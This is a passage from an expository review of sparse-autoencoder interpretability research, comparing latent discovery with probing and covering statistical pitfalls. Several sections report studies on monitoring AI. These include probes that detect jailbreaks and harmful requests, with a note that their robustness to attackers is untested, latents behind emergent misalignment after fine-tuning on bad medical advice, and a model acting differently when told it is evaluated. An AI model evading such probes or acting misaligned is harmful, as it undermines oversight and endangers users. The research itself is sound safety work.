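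A TopK latent fires only when its score is among the $k$ highest, which gives its firing region a more flexible shape. If the biases are zero, doubling an activation doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so which latents fire depends only on the activation's direction. But TopK uses the same $k$ for every input. Some concepts seem to need only one direction, while the days of the week lie on a circle and need two, so a fixed $k$ is bound to be too high for some inputs and too low for others.

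Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data and on activations from real models, and found that SAEs missed concepts that broke their assumptions. They also built an SAE called SpaDE, which allows for curved boundaries and concepts of different dimension, and it recovered concepts that the others had missed. They do not present SpaDE as a universal solution, since their argument implies that none exists. So failing to find a latent for a concept is weak evidence that the model lacks it, especially after trying only one kind of SAE.

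### Three claims of different strength

A reader who finds a coherent latent for some concept X might want to make any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus contains X | A search of the text | Judging how common X is from a page of top examples |
| The activations carry X | The latent separates new text with X from similar text without it | Relying on a high label score against random text |
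| The model represents X | The above, plus evidence that training produced the distinction and that the model uses it | Treating recurrence as proof |

Saying that activations "carry" X means only that someone could work out X from them. The random Pythia's activations carry the word "Stark" in this sense, although that model has learned nothing. A latent that appears in only one of 96 SAEs can also show that the activations carry X, because it is computed from them and can be tested on whether it predicts X on new text.

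To say that a model represents a concept is to claim that the model learned the concept and uses it. Contrast cases that keep the words the same, or a comparison with an untrained copy of the model, can show that the distinction came from training. Ablation and steering test whether the model uses it. A latent is more credible as a unit if it recurs in a second SAE, but a concept spread over several latents could be just as real even if none of them recurs.

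A narrow label for the "pone" latent, as the abbreviation for *PLOS ONE*, is well supported on all three counts. A text search can check the claim about the corpus. The latent's strong activations are specific to PLOS journals, and the latent and its match in the second one-layer model both promote the full stop that follows the abbreviation. This is good evidence that both models learned to recognise the abbreviation and predict its punctuation. It is not evidence that either model has a concept of scientific publishing, although someone reading a page of journal citations might choose that label.

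## How discovery differs from probing for a known concept

A researcher who wants to know whether a model recognises citations of *PLOS ONE* can do so without an SAE. They can collect texts with and without such citations and train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to predict which kind of text the model is processing. The result measures how well the activations reveal a concept the researcher already had in mind. A researcher browsing an SAE starts with a latent instead, and may find a concept by reading its top examples. This difference matters because the best-known studies in which SAEs did badly all tested concepts chosen in advance.

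### The two workflows

To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model and records an activation $x$ for each one, often at the last token. Logistic regression, the usual choice, then learns a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ that turn the activation into a probability:

$$P(\text{concept present}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Like a linear probe, an SAE's encoder takes the dot product of the activation with a learned direction, one for each latent. Labels determine the probe's direction, but a latent's direction only has to help reconstruct activations.

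The researcher then tests the probe on texts held back from training. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random text with the concept than to a random text without it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| | Probing | Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | A concept | A latent |
| Ends with | A classifier and its accuracy | A concept in words |
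| Needs | Labelled examples | A trained SAE, a large corpus and someone to read examples |
| Typical error | The probe learns something that merely accompanies the concept in the labelled data | The reader gives the latent the wrong label |
| What a failure suggests | A classifier of this kind can't read the concept from this layer | Very little, since the dictionary may simply lack a latent for it |

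Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues give examples of both errors in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* One of their datasets contains texts labelled as written by a person or by ChatGPT. A single latent separates the two with an AUC of 0.82, although it fires mostly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts in this dataset more often end in a full stop, and the human texts more often end in a space. A probe trained on the same labels can use the same cue, so a high score would not show that the model recognises AI writing. In another dataset, a latent separates Italian places from others with an AUC of 0.989, but its automated label is "names of researchers and scientific authors".

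Some researchers combine discovery and probing by searching a dictionary for the latent that best matches a known concept. Korznikov and colleagues point out that in a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents, some will match by chance. For example, if a reader has 50 texts with the concept and 50 without, and a dictionary of 16,384 unrelated latents whose scores are random and independent, the best latent would still have an AUC of about 0.73. Its AUC on new texts would be about 0.5, so the reader needs a second set of labelled texts to check the chosen latent.

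### The argument for a split

In *Position*, Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are weaker when the concept is an input to the task, as in checking whether a text mentions dogs, and stronger when it is the output, as in finding out what makes people click on a headline.

They call the second kind of concept "unknown", meaning only that the researcher can't say in advance which concept answers the question. The concept itself may be completely familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that it predicts clicks.

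Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are useful for discovering unknown concepts, but that there are strong alternatives for working with known ones. A probe can use the model's original activations, which contain more information than an SAE's reconstruction of them. Prompting is a good way to steer a model towards a known concept because developers train models to follow instructions. But neither method can list candidate concepts that nobody has named, whereas an SAE can produce a list that is short enough to search and detailed enough to be useful.

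The information argument is weaker than it sounds because latents could still put the remaining information in a form that a simple classifier can use more easily. Kantamneni and colleagues had hoped that they would.

Errors in a latent also do less damage in discovery than in detection. Once a reader has put a concept into words, people or a language model can annotate the texts for it directly, without the latent. Suppose a latent leads a reader to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, but it fires on only half of those headlines. Annotating all the headlines would still show whether the suspicion is right, whereas a detector built on the latent would miss half of the protest headlines.

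Their main example of success is HypotheSAEs, a method for finding properties of texts that predict an outcome. They also cite Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who looked inside a model as it wrote a rhyming couplet. Right after the first line, which ended in "grab it", a unit for "rabbit" was active, and the model then ended the second line with "rabbit". The units came from a method closely related to SAEs, and experiments that changed the model's activity supported the idea that it had planned the rhyme. A researcher would have had to guess that the model plans its rhymes before training a probe for "rabbit".

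### A test on 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAEs with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a named athlete plays basketball, or whether a tweet is happy. The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with up to 1,024 training examples per task.

To build an SAE probe, they found the $k$ latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, then trained logistic regression on those latents alone. They used 16 latents for probes that are easy to interpret and 128 for better performance. They compared these probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, applied to the original activations.

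Anyone who trains many SAE probes and reports the best test score will sometimes beat the standard methods by luck. To avoid this, the researchers chose the method with the best validation score for each task and recorded only that method's test score. They did this once with the standard methods alone and once with SAE probes added to the choices.

When SAE probes were available, the procedure selected one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, where a short list of meaningful latents might keep a probe from learning noise. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and mislabeled up to half of the training examples. On average, SAE probes did not meaningfully improve performance in any of these conditions.

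They also often did worse on eight tasks where the test data was of a different kind from the training data. The "living room" latent, which does not fire on French, had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on their French translations.

A weak baseline can also make SAEs look better than they are. When the researchers let SAE probes use latents from every token in a text, the share of datasets on which they outperformed standard probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the standard probes still used only the last token. When the researchers let the standard probes use the whole text too, the share fell to 8.7%.

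### Detection and steering in AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. They took the concepts from the labels of SAE latents on Neuronpedia, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. A language model wrote texts containing each concept. The detection test also included texts that use a related word in a different sense.

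A language model scored the steered answers on whether they included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall steering score runs from 0 to 2 and is low if any of the three scores is low.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, latent chosen using labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
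| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | – | 0.615 |

The difference-in-means method subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it and uses the result as a direction.

The two SAE rows are the most useful to someone who browses latents. Choosing a latent by its performance on labelled texts, instead of by its own label, raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. So the dictionaries usually had a latent that detected the concept fairly well, but choosing by label picked a different one. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the SAEs' bad results, since Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract properties.

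A score of 0.917 is not impressive here, because a classifier that only counts words did almost as well. Better latent labels might not have fixed steering either, since latents chosen using labelled texts steered slightly worse than latents chosen by their own labels. Probes steered worse than both, so SAEs beat probes at steering but lost to prompting and finetuning.

### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

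Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority, and explained the decision along with an experiment on detecting harmful requests (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025). Many of the requests included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get a model to comply with something it would normally refuse. The researchers trained probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others, using Gemma 2 9B.

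Researchers expected a probe on a few SAE latents to generalize better to new jailbreaks than an ordinary linear probe, because it would have less opportunity to learn irrelevant details. Instead, the linear probes did better and were nearly perfect even on the new data. Probes on a single latent scored lower, though the best came close in some cases. Probes on five or more latents were almost perfect on familiar data but generalized less well to the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data helped, but the linear probes still did better.

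Neel Nanda, who leads the team, suggested in an interview with 80,000 Hours that ordinary probes work so well because jailbreaks seem to stop a model from refusing a harmful request without removing its internal representation of the request as harmful. A probe can read that representation directly. Nanda also warned that people have had little opportunity to try to defeat such probes, so their accuracy against determined attackers is uncertain.

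Smith and colleagues say this experiment alone would not have changed their plans. They also considered the other negative results, known faults such as low sensitivity, and the shortage of cases in which SAEs beat a good alternative. They still recommend SAEs for exploring puzzling behaviour in a model.

It is unclear what the experiment shows about SAEs. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, argued in the discussion below the post that even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe on this task. He thought the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few concepts, rather than whether SAEs find the right concepts. Smith and colleagues write that they have become less sure that an ideal SAE should outperform one.

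Another commenter suggested that the model's own concept might differ slightly from the one in the test. If a latent tracks something that agrees with "harmful intent" in 98% of cases, it will score lower on the test than a probe trained on the test's definition, but it could still predict the model's behavior better.

### Partial reversals in 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) revisited steering in *Steering LLMs?*, replacing Neuronpedia's labels with tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They measured how well each latent's activity predicted each tag and kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters. When they steered Gemma 2 9B with these latents, the scores for several forums were about as high as LoRA's score in *AxBench*, but prompting still did better.

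The comparison with LoRA favours SAEs. The LoRA score was measured on Wu and colleagues' concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA on the tags. The tags are probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on the original concepts. A method that keeps only its 50 best matches also cannot steer towards every concept a user might ask for.

Even so, the result supports the view that bad labels were part of the problem. The latents that best predicted a tag also tended to steer the model towards it, even when Jørgensen and Hansen dropped the filter that selects latents for their effect on the output. But the improvement required labelled data, which someone searching for an unexpected concept doesn't have.

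Results on detection have changed less. Two newer papers use the 113 tasks mainly to compare dictionaries. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) presents a dictionary method that is more consistent between training runs and scores close to the strongest SAEs on these tasks. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a new training method on Pythia-160M and finds no gain over a standard SAE when a probe uses one, two or five latents. Neither result overturns the finding that ordinary probes are better at detection.

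### Objections to the split

Peng and colleagues proposed their distinction between discovery and probing for known concepts after the main results were known. With only two large negative studies and a few successes, many other distinctions would also separate the two groups. For instance, the negative studies put unusual effort into strong competing methods, so the successes might shrink if other researchers tested them as hard. A discovery task that compares the SAE with a strong alternative would be a fairer test of the distinction.

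*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* includes two small tests of this kind, and both count against a neat split between discovery and probing. In one, a latent that seems to fire on ungrammatical text often disagreed with the official labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. On inspection, the latent often seemed to be right. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with the official label on 25% of them. The latent seems to have exposed labelling errors, but the researchers later found that ordinary logistic regression picked out many of the same mislabelled sentences.

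The other test uses the dataset of human and AI texts. The researchers ran the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile, and the tokens it scored highest were punctuation. Reading the probe's top examples therefore revealed the same flaw that the latent had revealed.

An SAE still has some advantages in these cases. Its dictionary can separate cues that a probe may mix into one direction. On the CoLA sentences with wrong labels, the single latent was also considerably more accurate than logistic regression. More importantly, both examples began with a labelled dataset. Someone browsing latents at random has no labels to train a probe on, so these tests provide little evidence about that kind of discovery.

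Sparse autoencoders sometimes help with known concepts too. Peng and colleagues acknowledge a growing number of positive results, including one in which Arad and colleagues improved steering by choosing latents with a high output score.

Another objection is that known problems may matter more. A company that wants to block harmful requests knows what it is looking for, and a probe works well and takes little compute. In the discussion of the DeepMind post, Marks guessed that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from discovering problems that nobody anticipated, though that would still be a large share. In an earlier exchange with Marks, Nanda wrote that most good applications of SAEs so far involve discovery. Nanda leaned towards making discovery the field's main focus but saw good arguments on both sides.

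Marks sees more value in a case that fits neither discovery nor probing well, where the researcher knows the concept but has no data that isolates it. Suppose every nurse in a set of biographies is a woman and every professor is a man. A classifier trained to tell the professions apart may learn gender instead. The researcher knows gender is the problem but can't train a probe for it on this data, because the labels for gender and profession are identical. With an SAE, the researcher can examine the latents that the classifier relies on and remove the ones about gender.

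Marks and colleagues did this with a real set of biographies. Marks has since accepted that deleting gendered words also works well on that task, so the task was easier than it first seemed. The approach could still be useful for concepts that have no obvious list of words to delete.

### Concepts without a latent

A model may represent a concept even if a reader can't find a latent for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary.

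To look for a latent, they gave the model a short prompt naming the concept and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude wrote a label for each, and a person judged whether any label specifically named the concept. A latent that ranked below the top five or had a vague label would have counted as missing, so the true coverage may be somewhat higher than 60%.

How often a concept appears in the training text largely determines whether it gets a latent. Templeton and colleagues checked this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 examples of each. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below

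$$f \approx \frac{1}{\text{number of live latents}}$$

The largest dictionary has about 12 million live latents, so a borough has an even chance of having a latent if it is mentioned a little less than once per 12 million tokens. A borough mentioned once per 50 million tokens would probably have no latent, but a model trained on a trillion tokens of similar text would have seen its name 20,000 times, which may be enough to learn where it is.

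The rule is approximate. Templeton and colleagues counted mentions by searching for the name as a separate word, which overcounts elements such as lead, whose names have other meanings. They also could not tell whether frequency in the SAEs' training data or in Claude's matters, because the two datasets were very similar.

A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction as a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a latent for large non-capital cities and a latent for places in New York State, which together would identify New York City. No single latent's top examples would show only New York City, so a reader going through the dictionary one latent at a time would not find the concept. A probe for New York City could detect it because a probe can give weight to both latents' directions at once.

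A probe on the original activations can also use information that the SAE failed to reconstruct. In the DeepMind experiment, probes did slightly worse on the reconstructions than on the original activations, so some of the lost information was relevant to harmful intent. If a researcher can't find a latent for a concept, the natural next step is therefore to collect labelled examples and train a probe. If the probe also fails, the researcher should try other layers and token positions before concluding that the model lacks the concept.

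### From a discovered concept to a probe

Discovery and probing work well in sequence. The reader describes the concept a latent suggests, then uses a probe to detect it. The probe needs only one dot product per activation, and the SAE doesn't have to be run again.

The code-error latent in Claude 3 Sonnet would be a good starting point for training a probe. Once a reader has identified the concept as "errors in code", they can run many short programs and mark the ones that fail, which gives labels that don't depend on the latent. Training the probe on pairs of programs that differ only in the error would keep it from learning, for example, that faulty programs tend to be shorter. Testing the latent and the probe on the same new programs would then show how much the latent had missed.

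Few concepts have such a convenient source of labels. If a concept appears in one passage in 10,000, a random sample would need about a million passages to include 100 examples. Using the latent to find examples would leave whatever it misses out of both the training and test sets, and the probe's score would not reveal the gap. Some of the examples should therefore come from another source, as in a test of sensitivity. For "living rooms", they should include French sentences, so that the probe has a chance to learn the broader concept if the activations represent it.

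The reader can also browse latents to check labelled data before training a probe on it. Smith and colleagues did this with an early version of their harmful-request dataset. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. They then found that the harmless set contained questions, while every harmful request was an instruction. They removed this and other differences in format before training the probes they reported, so the SAE probably improved the results of the probes that outperformed it. They suspect that simpler methods would have found the same flaws given more time. Because the flaws are in the data, the SAE can come from a different model than the one the probe will monitor. For example, an SAE for a small open model could check a dataset meant for a much larger one.

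## Ranking latents to answer a question

Random browsing is a slow way to find rare latents, so in most recent work researchers score every latent and read only the highest-scoring ones. OpenAI's attribution ranking, which led to the "provocative" latent, works this way. The researcher chooses the question in advance, but the answer can still be "unknown" in Peng and colleagues' sense.

The score depends on the question:

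| Question | Score for each latent |
|---|---|
| What makes people click on a headline? | How well its activity predicts clicks |
| How do one model's answers differ from another's? | The difference in how often it is active |
| What do human raters reward? | How much it changes an answer's chance of winning |
| What did fine-tuning change in a model? | How closely its decoder direction matches the change in the model's activations |

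Some latent will always rank first, even if none is related to the question, so interpreting a ranked list takes more statistical care than browsing latents at random.

### Latents that predict an outcome

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, describe HypotheSAEs, Peng and colleagues' main example of successful discovery. One of the paper's datasets comes from the website Upworthy, which tested pairs of headlines for the same article by showing each visitor one of them at random. The question is what the more successful headlines have in common. The method has four steps:

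1. **Train a small SAE.** An embedding model turns each headline into one vector of 1,536 numbers. An SAE with roughly 1,000 latents learns to reconstruct these vectors, without using the clicks.
2. **Select latents.** A regression predicts clicks from the activity of all the latents, with an L1 penalty that sets most of the coefficients to zero. The researchers adjust the penalty until exactly 20 latents remain.
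3. **Label them.** GPT-4o compares ten headlines that activate a latent strongly with ten that activate it weakly, and writes a label for the difference. It does this three times, and the researchers keep the label that best separates strong from weak examples.
4. **Test the labels on held-out data.** GPT-4o mini marks which of the held-out headlines fit each label. A new regression then checks whether these marks predict clicks.

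One latent, whose label is about being surprised or shocked, is active on a headline that promises readers "A Big Surprise" in a story about the rescue of an injured dog. In the held-out data, headlines that fit this label beat their rivals about 16 percentage points more often than headlines that didn't. Headlines that asked the reader a direct question won about 12 points less often than those that didn't.

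The last step tests the label and not the latent, which matters because a latent can predict clicks while its label does not. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how far the two can differ. Let $S$ be the difference in average outcome between texts with and without a property. In the terms used earlier for testing labels, the limit is

$$|S_{\text{label}} - S_{\text{latent}}| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{specificity},\ \text{sensitivity})}{\min(P(\text{latent off}),\ P(\text{concept absent}))}$$

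The denominator is close to 1 for rare concepts, so if specificity and sensitivity are both 95%, the label's effect is within about 0.05 of the latent's. But the labels had an average F1 score of 0.84, and an F1 score is never below the lower of the two rates. For a label with that score, the limit on the gap is at least 0.16, and all but one of the 15 significant effects on headlines were no larger than that. The formula explains why accurate labels help, but the held-out test is still needed to show that a particular label predicts clicks.

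Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods on headlines, restaurant reviews and US congressional speeches. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. The table shows how many were significant on held-out data, and what each method cost to run on the speeches at January 2025 prices.

| Method | How it finds hypotheses | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total of 60 | Cost |
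|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | Labels predictive latents | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | Labels the units of a network trained to predict the outcome | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | Sorts texts into topics | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | Prompts a language model with examples | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

When the researchers removed the SAE but kept the rest of their procedure, the best version produced 30 significant hypotheses. Most of the advantage over the other methods therefore seems to come from the SAE. The SAE's labels were also more accurate and overlapped less, which helps because this test puts all 20 hypotheses in one regression, where overlapping ones are less likely to be significant.

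The gap is smaller for overall prediction. On restaurant reviews, HypoGeniC explained 78% of the variance in ratings and HypotheSAEs explained 76%. But some of HypoGeniC's best hypotheses, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", almost restate the rating. HypotheSAEs produced more specific ones, about food poisoning, rude staff and dishonest business practices.

These comparisons used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the researchers were testing their own method. Current models can read far more examples at once and reason about them better, so the gap between prompting and the researchers' method may be smaller now.

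### Latents that are more common in one set of texts

The same approach can compare the behaviour of two models, using only what they write. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) run both models' answers through a third "reader model", Llama 3.3 70B, which has an SAE with 65,536 latents. A latent counts as present in an answer if it is active on at least one token. A latent's score is the share of one model's answers in which it is present, minus the share for the other model. To find what distinguishes one model from several others, they subtract the highest share among the others.

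They then relabel the top 200 latents and have a language model condense them into at most ten hypotheses. Finally, a language-model judge checks every answer for each hypothesised property, so the reported frequencies do not depend on the latents.

Jiang and colleagues used this method to compare Grok-4 with nine other leading models of 2025 on 1,000 chat prompts. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than any of the others and invited further interaction 46 points more often. One prompt was a puzzle about eggs in a carton, ending with the question of how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the puzzle never mentions a basket, answered several possible versions of the question and asked for more context.

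This could be partly a habit of style. The full description of one of these hypotheses mentions phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to provide it", which a model could add to the end of any answer. A researcher could test this by comparing ambiguous prompts with unambiguous ones. A model that notices ambiguity should ask for clarification mainly on the ambiguous prompts.

Two of the paper's other results also need care. GPT-OSS-120B produced garbled special characters more often than the other models, by 35 points, but saving or transferring the text could have introduced them. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more structured answers to coding problems when told that it was being evaluated, by 19 points. But telling it that it was deployed in production had a similar effect, so the result is weak evidence that the model responds to evaluation in particular.

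The researchers compared the SAE method with two procedures in which a language model reads pairs of answers, lists the differences, and then summarises or clusters them. For the comparisons among ten models, the SAE method used 3.5 million tokens and the other two used 25.3 million and 27.5 million. The difference is large because the reader model in the SAE method processes each answer once, and researchers can reuse the result in every comparison. With only two sets of answers, the SAE method used about half as many tokens as the others.

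Accuracy followed a similar pattern. In comparisons among many models, the judge confirmed more of the SAE's hypotheses, and together they covered more of what was distinctive about the chosen model. In comparisons between two sets of answers, the methods did about equally well. A much simpler approach, giving GPT-5 both sets of texts, also worked well when there was one known difference to find. On two sets of film descriptions from different genres, GPT-5 scored 0.90 out of 1 for naming the difference, compared with 0.75 for the SAE. On sets that differed in tone, GPT-5 scored 0.78 and the SAE scored 0.80.

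The SAE is therefore most useful for comparing many datasets with many small differences. For a single comparison with one obvious difference, asking a good language model is easier and may be more accurate.

### What human raters reward

Developers train models on human preference data, in which a person sees two answers to a prompt and chooses the better one. Movva, Milli and colleagues (*What's In My Human Feedback?*, 2026) looked for the properties that people reward in seven such datasets. They subtracted the embedding of one answer from that of the other and trained an SAE on the differences, so each latent represents a way in which two answers can differ. Each SAE has only 32 latents, with about four active per pair, because larger SAEs gave more redundant latents and hardly improved predictions.

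For each latent, a regression then estimates its effect on the chance that answer A wins:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $z_j$ is the latent's activity and $\ell$ is the difference in length between the answers. People often prefer longer answers, so without $\ell$ a latent for headings could seem important only because answers with headings tend to be long.

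In data from LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, refusing a request had the largest effect, lowering an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. When the researchers read pairs on which the refusal latent was strongly active, they found correct refusals of toxic requests next to answers that often contained unsafe content. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset has the opposite preference, with engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing it lowering an answer's chance of winning by 14 percentage points. A developer who mixes these datasets is therefore training on conflicting signals.

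The researchers tested this interpretation by swapping the winner and the loser in the 1,000 LMArena comparisons where the refusal latent was most active. They then trained a reward model, which learns to predict human preferences, on the changed data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), while its accuracy on other tests stayed about the same. If the latent had tracked something unrelated to safety, such as short answers, the effect of the swap would probably not have been limited mostly to the safety test.

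It is less clear that the discovery required an SAE. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which measures traits chosen in advance, also found that votes on the same website do not favour less harmful answers. Movva and colleagues say that another study reached a similar conclusion by prompting language models and clustering their outputs. But they report that Inverse Constitutional AI, a prompting method designed for this kind of data, missed the preference, and that their own method found more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences.

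### What fine-tuning changed

A ranking can also compare a model with an earlier version of itself, using its activations instead of its answers. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025), a partial replication of OpenAI's work on GPT-4o, makes this comparison for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment. They ran each model on the same prompts before and after this training and recorded the average activation at the last token before the answer. The difference between the two averages is a vector, $\Delta$, that describes how the training shifted the model.

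They scored each latent by the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and $\Delta$, and kept the top 200 of 131,072. To interpret these, they read top-activating examples from chat data and the Pile, used labels written by Claude 4 Sonnet, and steered with each latent to see whether this made the model choose misaligned answers to 32 multiple-choice questions. They then picked ten latents per model by hand.

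In Llama, one of the ten is active on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play an evil character. Others respond to psychological manipulation, fraud and requests for nonsense. The ten for Qwen include latents for sarcasm and fictional villains. Removing the ten latents made misaligned answers much less common but did not eliminate them, and the text stayed coherent. This is good evidence that some of the latents contribute to the behaviour, though they don't fully explain it.

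The ten Llama latents have low similarity scores, between 0.08 and 0.13. The best match among 131,072 random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.07, so the weakest of the ten is barely above what chance would produce. The case for it depends on the later tests.

The researchers also fine-tuned a control copy of Llama on good data and were surprised that the same ten latents became stronger there too, though by less. Some of the shift must therefore come from something other than the bad advice, such as fine-tuning in general. Ranking latents by the difference between the two fine-tuned models, instead of the difference from the original, would remove the changes they share.

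### The statistical price of a long list

Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 latents that have nothing to do with clicks, using the usual 5% significance level. Each has a 5% chance of seeming to predict clicks, so about 500 will. If the dictionary also has 50 latents that do predict clicks, and the test detects 80% of them, the researcher gets 40 real hits and about 500 false ones, so about 93% of the hits are false.

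Reading a latent's top examples doesn't help to tell whether its concept attracts clicks. A latent for recipes will consistently have recipes as its top examples, whether or not recipes attract clicks. Someone who expects to find a reason why recipes attract clicks can then easily think of one.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 10,000 latents, the threshold becomes 0.05 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000005, and the expected number of false hits falls from 500 to 0.05. But detecting real but modest effects then takes much more data.

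Another remedy is to split the data. The researcher ranks the latents on one part, chooses the best 20, and tests only those on the rest. The correction then covers only 20 tests, so the threshold is 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025, which is the threshold HypotheSAEs uses.

| Approach | Threshold | Expected false hits | Test data needed for the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 500 | 1 |
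| Bonferroni for all 10,000 latents | 0.000005 | 0.05 | 3.7 times as much |
| Top 20 tested on new data | 0.0025 | 0.05 or less | 1.9 times as much |

The last column assumes an 80% chance of detecting the effect and leaves out the data used for ranking. Splitting the data also gives a fairer estimate of each effect, because latents at the top of a ranking are usually there partly by luck, which makes their effects look larger than they are. The researcher can also reword labels freely while exploring, because those attempts don't use the test data. If a label changes after the test, though, testing it again requires new data.

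Jiang and colleagues' comparison of models lacks this safeguard, because the judge checked the same answers that had produced the ranking. They also count a hypothesis as valid if the judge finds a difference of more than one percentage point. With 1,000 answers from each model and a property present in half of them, chance would typically produce a difference of about two points. The 46-point difference for Grok-4 is far too large to be due to chance, but some of the smallest differences they list, of 1.2 to 1.4 points, could be.

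They were more careful with a much riskier search. In the data used to fine-tune the model Tulu 3, they looked for latents in prompts that tended to occur with particular latents in answers. With 65,536 latents on each side, there are about 4.3 billion possible pairs. One strange result linked mathematics and lists in the prompt to "hope" in the answer, because many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct".

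To see if Tulu 3 had learned this, Jiang and colleagues wrote new prompts and ran the model on them. It used the phrase, sometimes even for coding problems if they had several parts and a named character. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model from the same family without this training, never did. The results on new prompts make the finding convincing even though the search covered billions of pairs. The language-model baseline had missed the pattern.

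### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists showed the danger of running many tests without correcting for their number. They put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran the standard analysis of the time. The analysis tested many small regions of the brain without this correction, and some seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a language model. The researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights and checked whether the main directions of variation at each layer correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they expect that a Bonferroni correction would remove these results.

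A probe trained on the random model's activations predicted sentiment better than chance. As with the random Pythia models, the activations still reflect which words are in the text, and words such as "awful" carry information about sentiment. The result isn't a statistical accident, so a correction for multiple tests can't remove it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the whole analysis on a randomised copy of the model and checking whether the result for the real model is clearly stronger. This check matters for the "misaligned persona" latents, which are meant to explain a model's behaviour, much more than for HypotheSAEs, whose conclusions are about headlines and readers. If new data show that surprise in headlines attracts clicks, that finding holds even if the latent that suggested it came from an untrained model.

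### Confounders

A latent can also predict the outcome on new data, pass every correction and still suggest the wrong explanation. In the Community Alignment preference dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to most of these prompts. The raters were probably rejecting answers that went off topic. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, because 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

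Irrelevance is a confounder here, a variable that correlates with the property and also affects the outcome. More data of the same kind would only confirm the misleading correlation. The researcher has to measure the confounder and compare cases where it is the same, for example by looking only at prompts where sustainability is relevant.

### A worked case from neutrino physics

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) took most of these precautions. It studied PolarBERT, a model trained on data from IceCube, a neutrino detector buried in Antarctic ice. A neutrino that interacts in or near the detector can produce a flash of light, which the sensors record as a series of pulses. PolarBERT turns these pulses into a vector of 256 numbers and uses it to estimate the direction the neutrino came from.

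The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on these vectors. They used a million simulated events, divided into five separate sets:

| Purpose | Share of events |
|---|---|
| Training the SAE | 75% |
| Choosing its settings | 10% |
| Finding latents that match a concept | 7% |
| Testing those latents | 6% |
| Testing their effect on the model's output | 2% |

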